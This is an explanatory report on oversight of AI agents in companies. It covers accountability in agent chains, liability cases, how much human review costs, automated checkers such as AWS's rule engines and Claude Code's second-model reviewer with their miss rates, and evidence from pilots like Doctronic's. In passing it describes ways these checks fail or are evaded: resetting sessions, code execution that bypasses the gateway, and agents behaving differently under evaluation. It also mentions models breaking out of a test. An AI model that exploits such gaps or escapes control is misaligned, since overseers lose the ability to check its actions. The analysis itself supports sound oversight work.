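It's harder to find the person responsible when agents divide up the work. Suppose one agent summarises each job application, another scores the summary and a third sends rejections to everyone below a cutoff. One candidate has a six-year employment gap from being a carer, but the first agent leaves out the reason because its instructions ask only for dates and employers. The second gives the candidate a low score, and the third sends the rejection. Each agent followed its instructions, and nobody at the company decided to reject people who had been carers.

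Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar problem at a financial institution that has to keep its advisory and trading businesses apart. An advisory agent reads confidential information about a pending deal and then gives a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may leave the advisory agent with information from both businesses. Neither agent did anything forbidden by itself, so someone who reviewed each one separately would find nothing wrong.

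One legal solution is to assess the whole chain of agents together. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat several linked agents as one AI system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The recruiting company could not avoid the rules by arguing that its first agent only writes summaries. The SCHUFA judgment has a similar effect when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

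Inside a company, managers can assign responsibility for the chain before it runs. At PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, three agents draft sections of internal reports. A named owner answers for whether the system suits its purpose, a technical team maintains it, and specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. The specialists matter most because an owner can answer for the system without understanding any single decision it made.

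### Who pays for a mistake

A person harmed by an agent's decision will usually turn first to the company that used the agent. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard the case of a passenger who had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Other courts may find the decision persuasive, but they don't have to follow it because it is a small-claims decision. The tribunal did not decide whether an airline could recover the money from its software supplier.

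A supplier may also be directly liable. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to go ahead against Workday, whose software employers use to screen applicants. The judge reasoned that employers had handed Workday part of the job of rejecting candidates, so it could count as their agent in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. The ruling was preliminary and did not find that Workday had discriminated.

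The AI Act divides compliance duties in a way that will also affect who has the evidence after a mistake. A company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The box company would take on these duties if it used a general office assistant that was not classed as high-risk to screen applicants, because that would change the assistant's purpose.

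In that case the original provider must normally give the company technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But the provider doesn't have to give any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces July's amendments. The box company would then have all of a provider's duties without a right to help from the original provider, which understands the system best.

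Suppliers of models and tools for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access they will supply. This requirement exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models released under free and open-source terms. These rules start on the same postponed dates as the rest of the high-risk regime, and they don't determine who pays compensation.

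The EU's new product liability law won't help much in these cases either. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets people claim without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. But it covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, not purely financial losses. The box company could not use it to recover a wrong payment, and the rejected candidate could not claim lost wages. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

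How the deployer, the platform and the model supplier divide costs therefore depends largely on their contracts. IMDA advises companies to check the contract terms on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider using the agent if those terms have gaps. A small company on a platform's standard terms will probably have little room to negotiate.

### Ten thousand decisions a day

The most common objection to human approval is that there are too many decisions. The number of reviewers a company needs is:

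$$\text{reviewers} = \frac{\text{decisions per day} \times \text{share reviewed} \times \text{minutes per decision}}{60 \times \text{hours per reviewer per day}}$$

If a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day. That would require 42 people working eight hours each, or 56 if they can concentrate for only six of those hours.

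Each of those 42 people would have to judge about 240 cases a day and formally answer for every decision, without much chance to understand any of them. Experiments are needed to measure how many errors such reviewers catch, but the workload alone makes it more likely that their review would be symbolic, like the kind the Amsterdam court rejected.

If the company sends only 3% of the decisions to a person, the workload drops to 300 cases a day, or ten hours of work, which one or two reviewers can manage. Supporters of human review therefore reply that a person should approve decisions that are few and consequential, such as dismissals, but need not approve each password reset.

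Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, shows how this might work. It scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%, and the agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

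With the same split, a company that makes 10,000 decisions a day would send 3,000 to reviewers. At two minutes each, the reviews would take 12 or 13 people, and others would have to handle the 1,000 decisions the agent isn't allowed to make. The 3% figure may therefore be too optimistic for many companies, and two minutes is a short time to check a technical diagnosis.

The way a company chooses its 3% is just as important. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 decisions are wrong because of the same fault. The chance that a random 3% sample includes at least one of them is:

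$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$$

A random sample can therefore reveal a repeated fault with little reviewing, but on average it includes only three of the 100 wrong decisions. The other 97 stand unless the company goes back and looks for them. Reviewing the most consequential decisions protects the people with the most to lose, but misses faults that affect many small payments.

The reply is weakest when decisions are both important and numerous. A large lender might receive 10,000 loan applications a day and refuse 4,000, and each refusal could matter a great deal to the applicant. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, the lender would need about 167 people to approve every refusal beforehand. Reviewing only appeals, at the same 20 minutes each, would take eight or nine people if 5% of refused applicants appealed.

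For such a lender, appeals are the only affordable way to give individual cases real attention. Random samples are still necessary, because many people with good grounds to appeal never will. Appeals also come too late for some harms, such as a lost home or a payment that the company cannot recover. When a decision could cause such harm, a person has to approve it before it takes effect, even if that means the agent handles fewer cases.

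## The view that automated checks must do most of the watching

A company whose agents make 10,000 decisions a day would need dozens of people to review them all. Many companies that build models and agent platforms, and some researchers, think software should check each action before it runs and call a person only when necessary. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a rule engine for this purpose. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* says human approval "will always have a role" but warns that relying mainly on it tires reviewers and sacrifices the agent's autonomy.

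Figures from programming agents support the point about tired reviewers. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of requests to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A high approval rate is partly to be expected, since most single commands are harmless. But many users turn the requests off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

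In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate how much work a second model can take over at OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions by Codex, the company's programming agent, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little harm. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. A reviewing agent approves 713 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue, so it has to ask a person only three times. If each interruption takes two minutes, the time people spend falls from 24 hours to six minutes.

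An accounts department would probably save less, because an agent can test code in a sandbox but cannot pay a supplier in one. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in this view, since their agents are worth more to customers when they run without interruption.

### Fixed rules at the gateway

AWS's engine is a policy decision point, the central checking service that the access view also recommends. It sits between the agent and its tools. The engine has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), and Microsoft released an open-source one in April. At the box company, such an engine would work like this:

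1. The agent requests a payment of $12,400, and the gateway holds the request.
2. The gateway adds facts that the model cannot change, such as the identity in the access token.
3. The engine compares the request with the company's rules. One rule might permit payments up to $20,000, and another might forbid payments to suppliers under investigation.
4. If at least one rule permits the payment and none forbids it, the gateway passes it on. Otherwise it refuses.

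The engine always gives the same answer to the same request, and a persuasive invoice doesn't change that answer. But its decisions are only as accurate as the facts it receives. In one of AWS's examples, a customer with "Platinum" status who orders at least 50 items gets a bulk discount. The status comes from the token, but the quantity comes from the model's request. If the customer ordered 40 items and the model writes 60, the rule allows the discount.

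VeriWeave Govern, the system that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built, asks for evidence as well. Its decision on a proposed action *x* is:

$$
D(x)=\begin{cases}
\text{deny} & \text{if any matching rule forbids it}\\
\text{review} & \text{if a rule requires review, evidence is missing, or no rule matches}\\
\text{allow} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The engine works down the list and stops at the first line that applies, so a rule that permits an action can never override one that forbids it. Each rule names the type of evidence it needs. If paying for boxes requires a goods receipt, no number of emails from the supplier can replace it. Alongside these fixed rules, a statistical model trained on invented examples scores each document on whether it is current, properly signed and from a reliable source.

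### A second model that judges intent

A fixed rule can compare a payment with a limit, but it can't tell what an employee meant by "sort out this supplier's account". Anthropic and OpenAI use a second language model for such questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead without a check. So do edits to files in the user's project, which the user can review later.
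2. For most other actions, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The system withholds the agent's explanations and everything its tools returned.
3. The second model gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If the answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system asks a person, or stops if nobody is available.

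Withholding the agent's explanations from the checker prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision, and withholding tool results keeps planted text in those results from reaching it. But the checker then can't tell whether the agent looked up an account number or made it up.

Anthropic's tests show what the second look (step 4) changes:

| Test set | First answer only | With the second look |
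|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff used | Blocked 8.5% of harmless actions | Blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second look removes most false alarms, but it also misses more of the dangerous actions. The middle row has only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. A later version caught far more of the dangerous commands than human reviewers did, although Willison points out that it still missed 11% of them.

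In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague remark as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up" has not necessarily agreed to have earlier work deleted.

OpenAI has a similar check for Codex, which it calls "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because it changes who answers the agent's request without widening the agent's permissions.

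Both systems were designed for programmers, who give their agents instructions as they work. The invoice agent starts from an email, so its checker would have to rely on the accounts department's standing request to pay invoices that match the contract. The checker should detect that raising the contract price to $4.60 is not part of that request. But, like CaMeL, it would probably let a convincing false invoice through.

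### Harmful combinations of permitted actions

Reading customer records and emailing an outsider may each be allowed, but together they can leak data, as in the earlier emailed report example. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) explains that ordinary rule engines miss this because they evaluate each request separately. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, Microsoft's engine keeps no history between requests. AWS's original engine didn't either.

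Kaptein and colleagues define a policy that takes the earlier steps into account:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \longrightarrow [0,1]$$

Here *A* is the agent, $P_i$ is its path so far, $s^*$ is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break policy *j*. The same inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can recompute a decision later. Ordinary access control is a special case that considers only the agent and the type of action.

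Their policy against data leaks requires the company to grade its data by sensitivity. When an agent proposes to send something outside, the policy divides the highest grade the agent has touched during the task by the top of the scale:

$$\pi_{\text{leak}} = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

For any other action the result is zero. Suppose the box company uses a scale from 0 to 10:

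| What the agent does | Highest grade so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a price list, grade 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads customer records, grade 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Proposes an email to an outsider | 8 | 0.8 |

If the company blocks anything that scores above 0.7, the email isn't sent. If the agent had not read the customer records, the same email would have scored 0.1. However, this policy doesn't check what the email contains, so it would also block a harmless reply to a customer whose record the agent had just read.

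Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of all the policies into one score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1-\pi_j)$$

Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, which might stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula treats the policies as independent, although several may react to the same fact. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet has enough data to turn such scores into reliable probabilities. Their paper reports no experiments, and two of the researchers work at Kyvvu, which is developing a product of this kind.

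AWS added rules about sequences to its engine in August 2026, using a new language called Dogwood. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* allows a transfer only to an account that the agent looked up within the past hour. If the box company's lookup tool reads only the company's own supplier file, this rule will block a transfer to a bank account planted in an invoice. Another rule makes each approval valid for one transfer, so the engine refuses a second payment on the same approval.

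These rules are easy to get slightly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap that fails when three $2,000 transfers arrive together. The rule adds up only completed transfers, and none has finished when the engine checks the next one. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, would stop the third.

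According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine's rules can also look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. The program that calls the gateway chooses the session number, so it can reset a running total by starting a new session. AWS therefore warns against using limits on running totals to stop a determined caller. These limits would also miss a large bill that a supplier splits between Monday and Wednesday.

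### What the research systems measured

Tallam tested only the core of a rule engine, which took a few millionths of a second per decision, and left a test with live agents for later. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues ran VeriWeave on 60,000 computer-generated cases from fields such as healthcare, finance and public administration, some with outdated evidence or forged signatures. VeriWeave gave the right answer in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action it should have stopped. Ordinary permissions based on job roles got 58.6% right. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, VeriWeave wrongly allowed actions in 28.7% of the cases.

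These results are weak evidence of how the engine would perform in a live workflow, because the researchers designed both the engine and the benchmark's correct answers around the same ideas of evidence and review. Role-based permissions don't account for either, so they were bound to do badly. Every case also came with separate fields for the action's purpose, destination and sensitivity, which a real company would have to fill in correctly. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites research showing that small choices in a benchmark's design can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

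VeriWeave did less well when other people supplied the answers. Two people independently judged 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, without seeing any system's decisions, and agreed on every one. VeriWeave matched them on 80%, while Gemma 4 31B, a general language model with no rule engine, matched them on 97.3%. Neither system allowed anything the two people would have stopped. All 30 of VeriWeave's errors were actions it sent for review that both people would have allowed.

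VeriWeave therefore sent 50 of the 150 cases to a person. At that rate, a company making 10,000 decisions a day would have about 3,300 to review. At two minutes per review, that would occupy 14 people full-time. An ordinary day would probably have more easy cases than this test, but a cautious engine can still bring back much of the workload it was meant to remove.

The lack of wrong approvals is encouraging but not conclusive. Only 70 of the scenarios called for review or refusal, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 4%. The two people also agreed perfectly, which suggests the scenarios were clearer than much real work.

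### What a check cannot see

AWS's rules apply only to tool calls that pass through its gateway. An agent that can write and run programs may be able to contact another service directly. It may also run a long program that the engine records as a single step, so the record doesn't show what the program did. Kaptein and colleagues say that a company must prevent this by restricting where agents can run code. If the agent belongs to an outside supplier, the company may receive only a log after the work is done.

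Some actions skip the check by design. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex's reviewer does not check actions the sandbox already allows. Claude Code's checker also skips most edits to project files. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test, found that Claude Code's checker missed more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it skips those edits.

Automated checks can also fail when records are kept separately. Suppose an agent on one platform reads customer records and passes a summary to an agent on another, which emails it to an outsider. Neither platform has a record of both the reading and the emailing, so neither can apply a rule about the combination. Even on AWS, the history carries over to another company's software only if that software forwards a special token. A payment service also keeps its own records, so the gateway may have a "submitted" reply for a payment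 that the bank later rejected.

Microsoft has proposed a common specification for where and how to check agents, because companies now scatter their rules across prompts, application code, filters and separate engines. The specification could make the rules more consistent, but only on platforms that adopt it.

Other problems appear only in logs that are too long for anyone to read. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, OpenAI therefore has a model read its internal programming agents' sessions after they end and send suspicious ones to people. This review can reveal a pattern spread over hundreds of steps, but it happens too late to stop a payment made during the session.

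Koch and Wellbrock suggest four questions for deciding where a rule belongs. Can software observe the event, decide whether it breaks the rule, and intervene in time? If not, could the company's records show afterwards what happened? At the box company, the answers might look like this:

| Rule | Difficulty | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only bank accounts in the supplier file | None | An automated check before payment |
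| Give each of two suppliers at least 40% of the year's orders | No single order breaks the rule | An audit of the records |
| Treat applicants with career gaps fairly | People disagree about what is fair | Human judgement |
| The model's supplier must not keep contract data | The company cannot observe this | The choice of supplier and the contract |

### When the check itself fails

Critics worry that a second model checking the agent's work may misunderstand the same things the agent does. Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 decisions are wrong. A checker that misses 17% of errors, whatever their cause, would miss 17. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it may miss all 50 of those and eight or nine of the other 50.

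Anthropic's 17% already reflects some of this overlap, because the dangerous actions in that test came from Claude's own sessions. But an employee had refused those actions or a later review had flagged them, so the test would not include a mistake that looked reasonable to everyone.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The agent has to finish a task, so it tends to treat a restriction as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, should also reduce shared errors. These are good reasons to expect a second model to help, but they don't show that its errors will be independent of the agent's. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their system is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

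Fixed rules don't share a model's misunderstandings, but people can write them incorrectly. AWS gives the example of a refund rule for gold or platinum customers where somebody wrote "and" instead of "or". Since no customer is both, nobody could get a refund. In another example, a discount rule covered orders of 100 items or more and orders of fewer than 100, so every order qualified.

AWS's analysis software turns rules into mathematical formulas and can find both mistakes. It cannot detect an outdated rule, such as the payment limit in the consulting-firm example, because the old rule is still logical. InfoQ reports that this analysis also doesn't work on Dogwood's rules about sequences. A company can first run those rules in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. That should quickly expose a rule that blocks legitimate invoices, but a rule that allows a rare fraud could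 go unnoticed for months.

Too many false alarms can also make a check ineffective, because people start to bypass it. When OpenAI introduced an automated reviewer for its programmers' code, it chose to have the reviewer catch slightly fewer problems in return for fewer false alarms.

The most difficult objection is that a company using an automated check must still trust whoever runs it. Someone who can change the check's rules can get a fraudulent payment approved without touching the agent. If the engine that runs the check breaks down, the company has to stop its agents or let them run unchecked, and Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping them wherever the law requires control. VeriWeave links its records so that changing one breaks the chain. But an attacker who controls the whole store can rebuild the chain, unless the company has signed the chain or keeps a copy of its latest link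 elsewhere.

Supporters can answer that one engine is easier to guard than thousands of separate decisions. AWS's design lets security staff set the rules without changing the agent's code, so a company can stop the people who run an agent from also deciding what it may do. This argument is persuasive for fixed rules, which an auditor can read and test. It is less persuasive when the checker is a second model, especially if the same company supplies both the agent and the checker, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

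## Whether agents should be given high-stakes decisions yet

A company can avoid some of these problems by not letting agents make serious decisions. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, and never to give them unrestricted access. Many companies that sell or use agents think such limits waste much of what the technology can already do. They add that people doing the same work also make mistakes that nobody notices.

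### The case for restraint

The agencies argue that nobody can reliably predict what an agent will do. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require a restart. Testing may not reveal this, since current tests reproduce only part of real working conditions and a model may behave differently during an evaluation. Greater autonomy also increases the damage from any design flaw or wrong setting.

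A company that can't predict which serious mistakes its agent will make should choose tasks where even an unexpected mistake would be tolerable. The agencies therefore put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive, low-value process is needed before automating it.

This advice applies "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", but the agencies don't explain how to tell when that has happened. In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the ACSC's parent agency, repeated that companies should start with lower-risk uses. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for that test, so the incident is weak evidence about ordinary office agents.

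In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, argue that fully autonomous agents should never be built. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the fourth, developers decide which tools exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how. At the fifth, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance.

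They consider how giving up human control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Efficiency and some other benefits can grow, but so do the risks of errors, leaks and steps that are safe individually but harmful in combination. A fully autonomous system could also override the human control that keeps those risks tolerable, and they find no clear benefit to justify this. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

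Mitchell and colleagues relied on research papers, news and product marketing, so their claim that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgement, not a measurement. They would not ban the invoice agent, which is at the fourth level, but their argument implies that the box company should have a good reason for each extra freedom it gives the agent.

### The case for wider use

Supporters of wider use compare agents with the people who do the work today. In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the startup Doctronic use an AI agent to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled it would not intervene.

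Medical Economics (2026) quotes Doctronic's argument that renewing a blood pressure drug a patient has taken unchanged for two years "doesn't require much clinical judgement". A patient who runs out and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses and risk a stroke.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepts much of this in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It points out that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can give some refills using only dispensing records. Requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would therefore hold AI to a stricter standard than several existing services. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because pharmacists talk to patients face to face and full records matter most for long-term conditions.

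The memorandum also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which would be about 37,500 deaths. That share includes patients who can't afford the drug.

Developers also say that models can handle more than people let them do, which Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". Its programming agent's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Programmers can discard failed attempts, but a 50% success rate is too low for paying a company's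 invoices.

Strict rules can also backfire. Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, covers AWS's interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking for it. AWS sells agent services and benefits from this argument, but the argument is plausible because many companies have found agents that their security staff didn't know about.

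### What live deployments have measured

In August 2024, Alibaba ran a randomised trial on its shopping site Taobao. It gave 302 customer service workers an agent that answered standard questions under their supervision, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats:

| Chats | Duration | Customers returning with the same problem within seven days | Rating out of 5 |
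|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the agent | 16.8% shorter | No significant change | 0.412 lower |
| Unsuitable, so workers handled them | 1.8% shorter | No significant change | 0.091 higher |
| All | 3.2% shorter | No significant change | No significant change |

The agent saved time without leaving noticeably more problems unsolved, but customers liked it less. A person took over in 65% of its chats. In the rest, customers' ratings were 0.858 points lower than in similar chats with people, although customers were no more likely to return. Wang and colleagues think the agent's style of communication probably explains the lower ratings.

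The agent saved only about 15 seconds per chat overall, because fewer than 6% of chats were suitable for it. A current model could probably handle more chats. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial.

In another Alibaba experiment, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the AI assisted workers instead of taking over chats. The workers finished faster and received higher ratings, again with no significant effect on repeat contacts. The two experiments covered different work, but the second suggests that a company can get some of the benefit without letting the AI make the decisions.

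Utah's results are less certain. During the pilot's first phase, a doctor must authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the agent recommended it. At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that the first doctor didn't approve and about 22 that neither doctor approved.

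Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements on a small sample, and the state has started an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. A doctor had to authorise each renewal, so this record can't show how safe the agent would be on its own.

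The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the pilot only after it began, called in April for its immediate suspension. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Utah kept the pilot running, but in May its AI office proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and similar drugs from the list.

Neither Alibaba nor Utah cancelled its project. But companies have little reason to publish results from agents they switch off, so published results probably make agents look more successful than they are.

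### Small decisions that add up

Doctronic and the licensing board disagree partly because Doctronic considers one renewal for a stable patient, while the board worries about a patient who keeps renewing without a reassessment and stays on outdated treatment for months or years. A single 30-day renewal may be low-risk even if 12 in a row without a reassessment are not.

The AI office's proposal for certain drugs that prevent blood clots takes this into account. It would allow an initial 30-day supply, then require a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a doctor's review twice a year after that. Classifying the drugs was also difficult, because clinical experts had removed riskier ones before the launch and flecainide remained.

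Small payments add up in a similar way:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{number of decisions} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{loss per error}$$

If an agent handles 10,000 invoices a day and overpays 2% of them by $40, the company loses $8,000 a day, or $2 million over 250 working days. No single overpayment would look serious. Anthropic found that most tool calls are low-risk, but it scored each call separately, so the finding doesn't measure how much those calls could cost a company together.

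Clerks overpay suppliers too, as supporters of wider use can fairly point out, but average error rates don't show whether errors are spread out or come all at once. Suppose clerks process 10,000 invoices a day and get 100 wrong. An agent makes no mistakes for 199 days, but on the 200th a fault causes it to get all 10,000 wrong. It averages 50 errors a day, half as many as the clerks, but the company might not survive that one day.

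Much of the disagreement arises because supporters of wider use mostly compare average performance, while the agencies worry about the day an agent makes serious mistakes. A daily payment limit keeps that day's losses small enough for the company to survive and still lets it keep most of the savings.

### Permissions that widen

Users tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let its programming agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

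Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, which is reasonable for programmers watching a screen. But nobody is there to interrupt an invoice agent that runs overnight. The figures also compare different users, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

Utah is considering more autonomy too. Doctors judged that the agent was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated on clinical grounds, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. In the second phase, doctors will review renewals afterwards, although accounts differ on how many. Fierce Healthcare reports a 10% sample, while Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

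In October, Utah approved its first AI pilot for initial prescriptions, in which Nolla Health's system will prescribe acne treatments with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Three new Utah pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

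Both sides accept that a company can widen an agent's role as evidence accumulates. AWS compares this to a new employee's probation and advises companies to keep the option of narrowing the role again. But the evidence has to be relevant to the new job. For example, an AI system's success at renewing blood pressure prescriptions is little evidence that it can choose a patient's first acne treatment.

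### Reversibility as a test

Subject matter is a convenient way to decide which tasks are high-risk, and the EU's AI Act relies on it heavily. But it can be a poor guide to individual actions:

| Action | Risk judged by subject | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a known supplier $12,400 too early | High, because it involves money | Usually |
| Emailing customer records to an outsider | Low, if it looks like routine correspondence | No |
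| Rejecting a job applicant | High, because it involves employment | Often only until someone else gets the job |
| Renewing a heart drug | High, because it involves medicine | The prescription, but perhaps not the harm |

Reversibility also depends on how soon somebody notices the error:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{undo}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

An agent's error can be reversed only if someone notices and undoes it before the harm becomes permanent. If an employer fills a job after ten days, a three-week appeal comes too late to give a rejected applicant that job. Unwatched decisions are often less reversible than they look because their errors take longer to notice.

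Reversibility is a better test than subject matter, but it isn't enough. A company can later pay 10,000 refunds that its agent wrongly refused, but the customers go without the money until then. ASD's ACSC recommends grading actions by potential impact and likelihood as well as reversibility. This works best if the company also grades the combined effect of everything the agent could do before the next review. The box company could then reasonably let its agent pay known suppliers up to a daily limit, but require approval before the agent emails customer records.

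### Evidence that would change minds

The agencies' case would be weaker if an agent made many decisions without review and independent experts later found few serious errors in them. By the rule of thumb from the prompt injection tests, 3,000 independent cases without a serious error would suggest a true error rate below about 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 such cases. Doctronic's first phase covers only 250 patients, so even if no doctor had checked the agent's work and it made no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. A company would also need new evidence after changing the model.

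Mitchell and colleagues would need to see a substantial benefit that only full autonomy could provide, and a reliable way to verify that a fully autonomous system stays within the limits humans set.

Supporters of wider use should become more cautious if agents' errors turn out to come in large clusters, or if companies widen permissions faster than they check the results. Their argument about delay would weaken if agents didn't improve access to services. Utah could test this by offering AI prescription renewals to a random half of the patients who want them, then comparing missed doses and hospital admissions between the two groups.

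## Whether people or automated checks catch more dangerous actions

Requiring human approval protects a company only if people refuse dangerous actions. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, most people approved them.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic's automated check, a second model that judges actions before they run, also judged these commands:

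| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. Those six were 5% of the commands the check missed, so the testers were a poor backup for it.

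The testers also got worse with repetition. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. But fatigue can't explain most of the gap between the testers and the check, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

More likely, they weren't looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players tried to spot threats among an agent's requests. Over about 40,000 plays, they missed roughly one threat in three. The rates aren't directly comparable with those in Anthropic's study, because the players and commands were different. But many people can evidently recognise a dangerous command when that is their task. The game's creator adds that several prompts lacked the context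 players needed to judge them.

### How far the result carries

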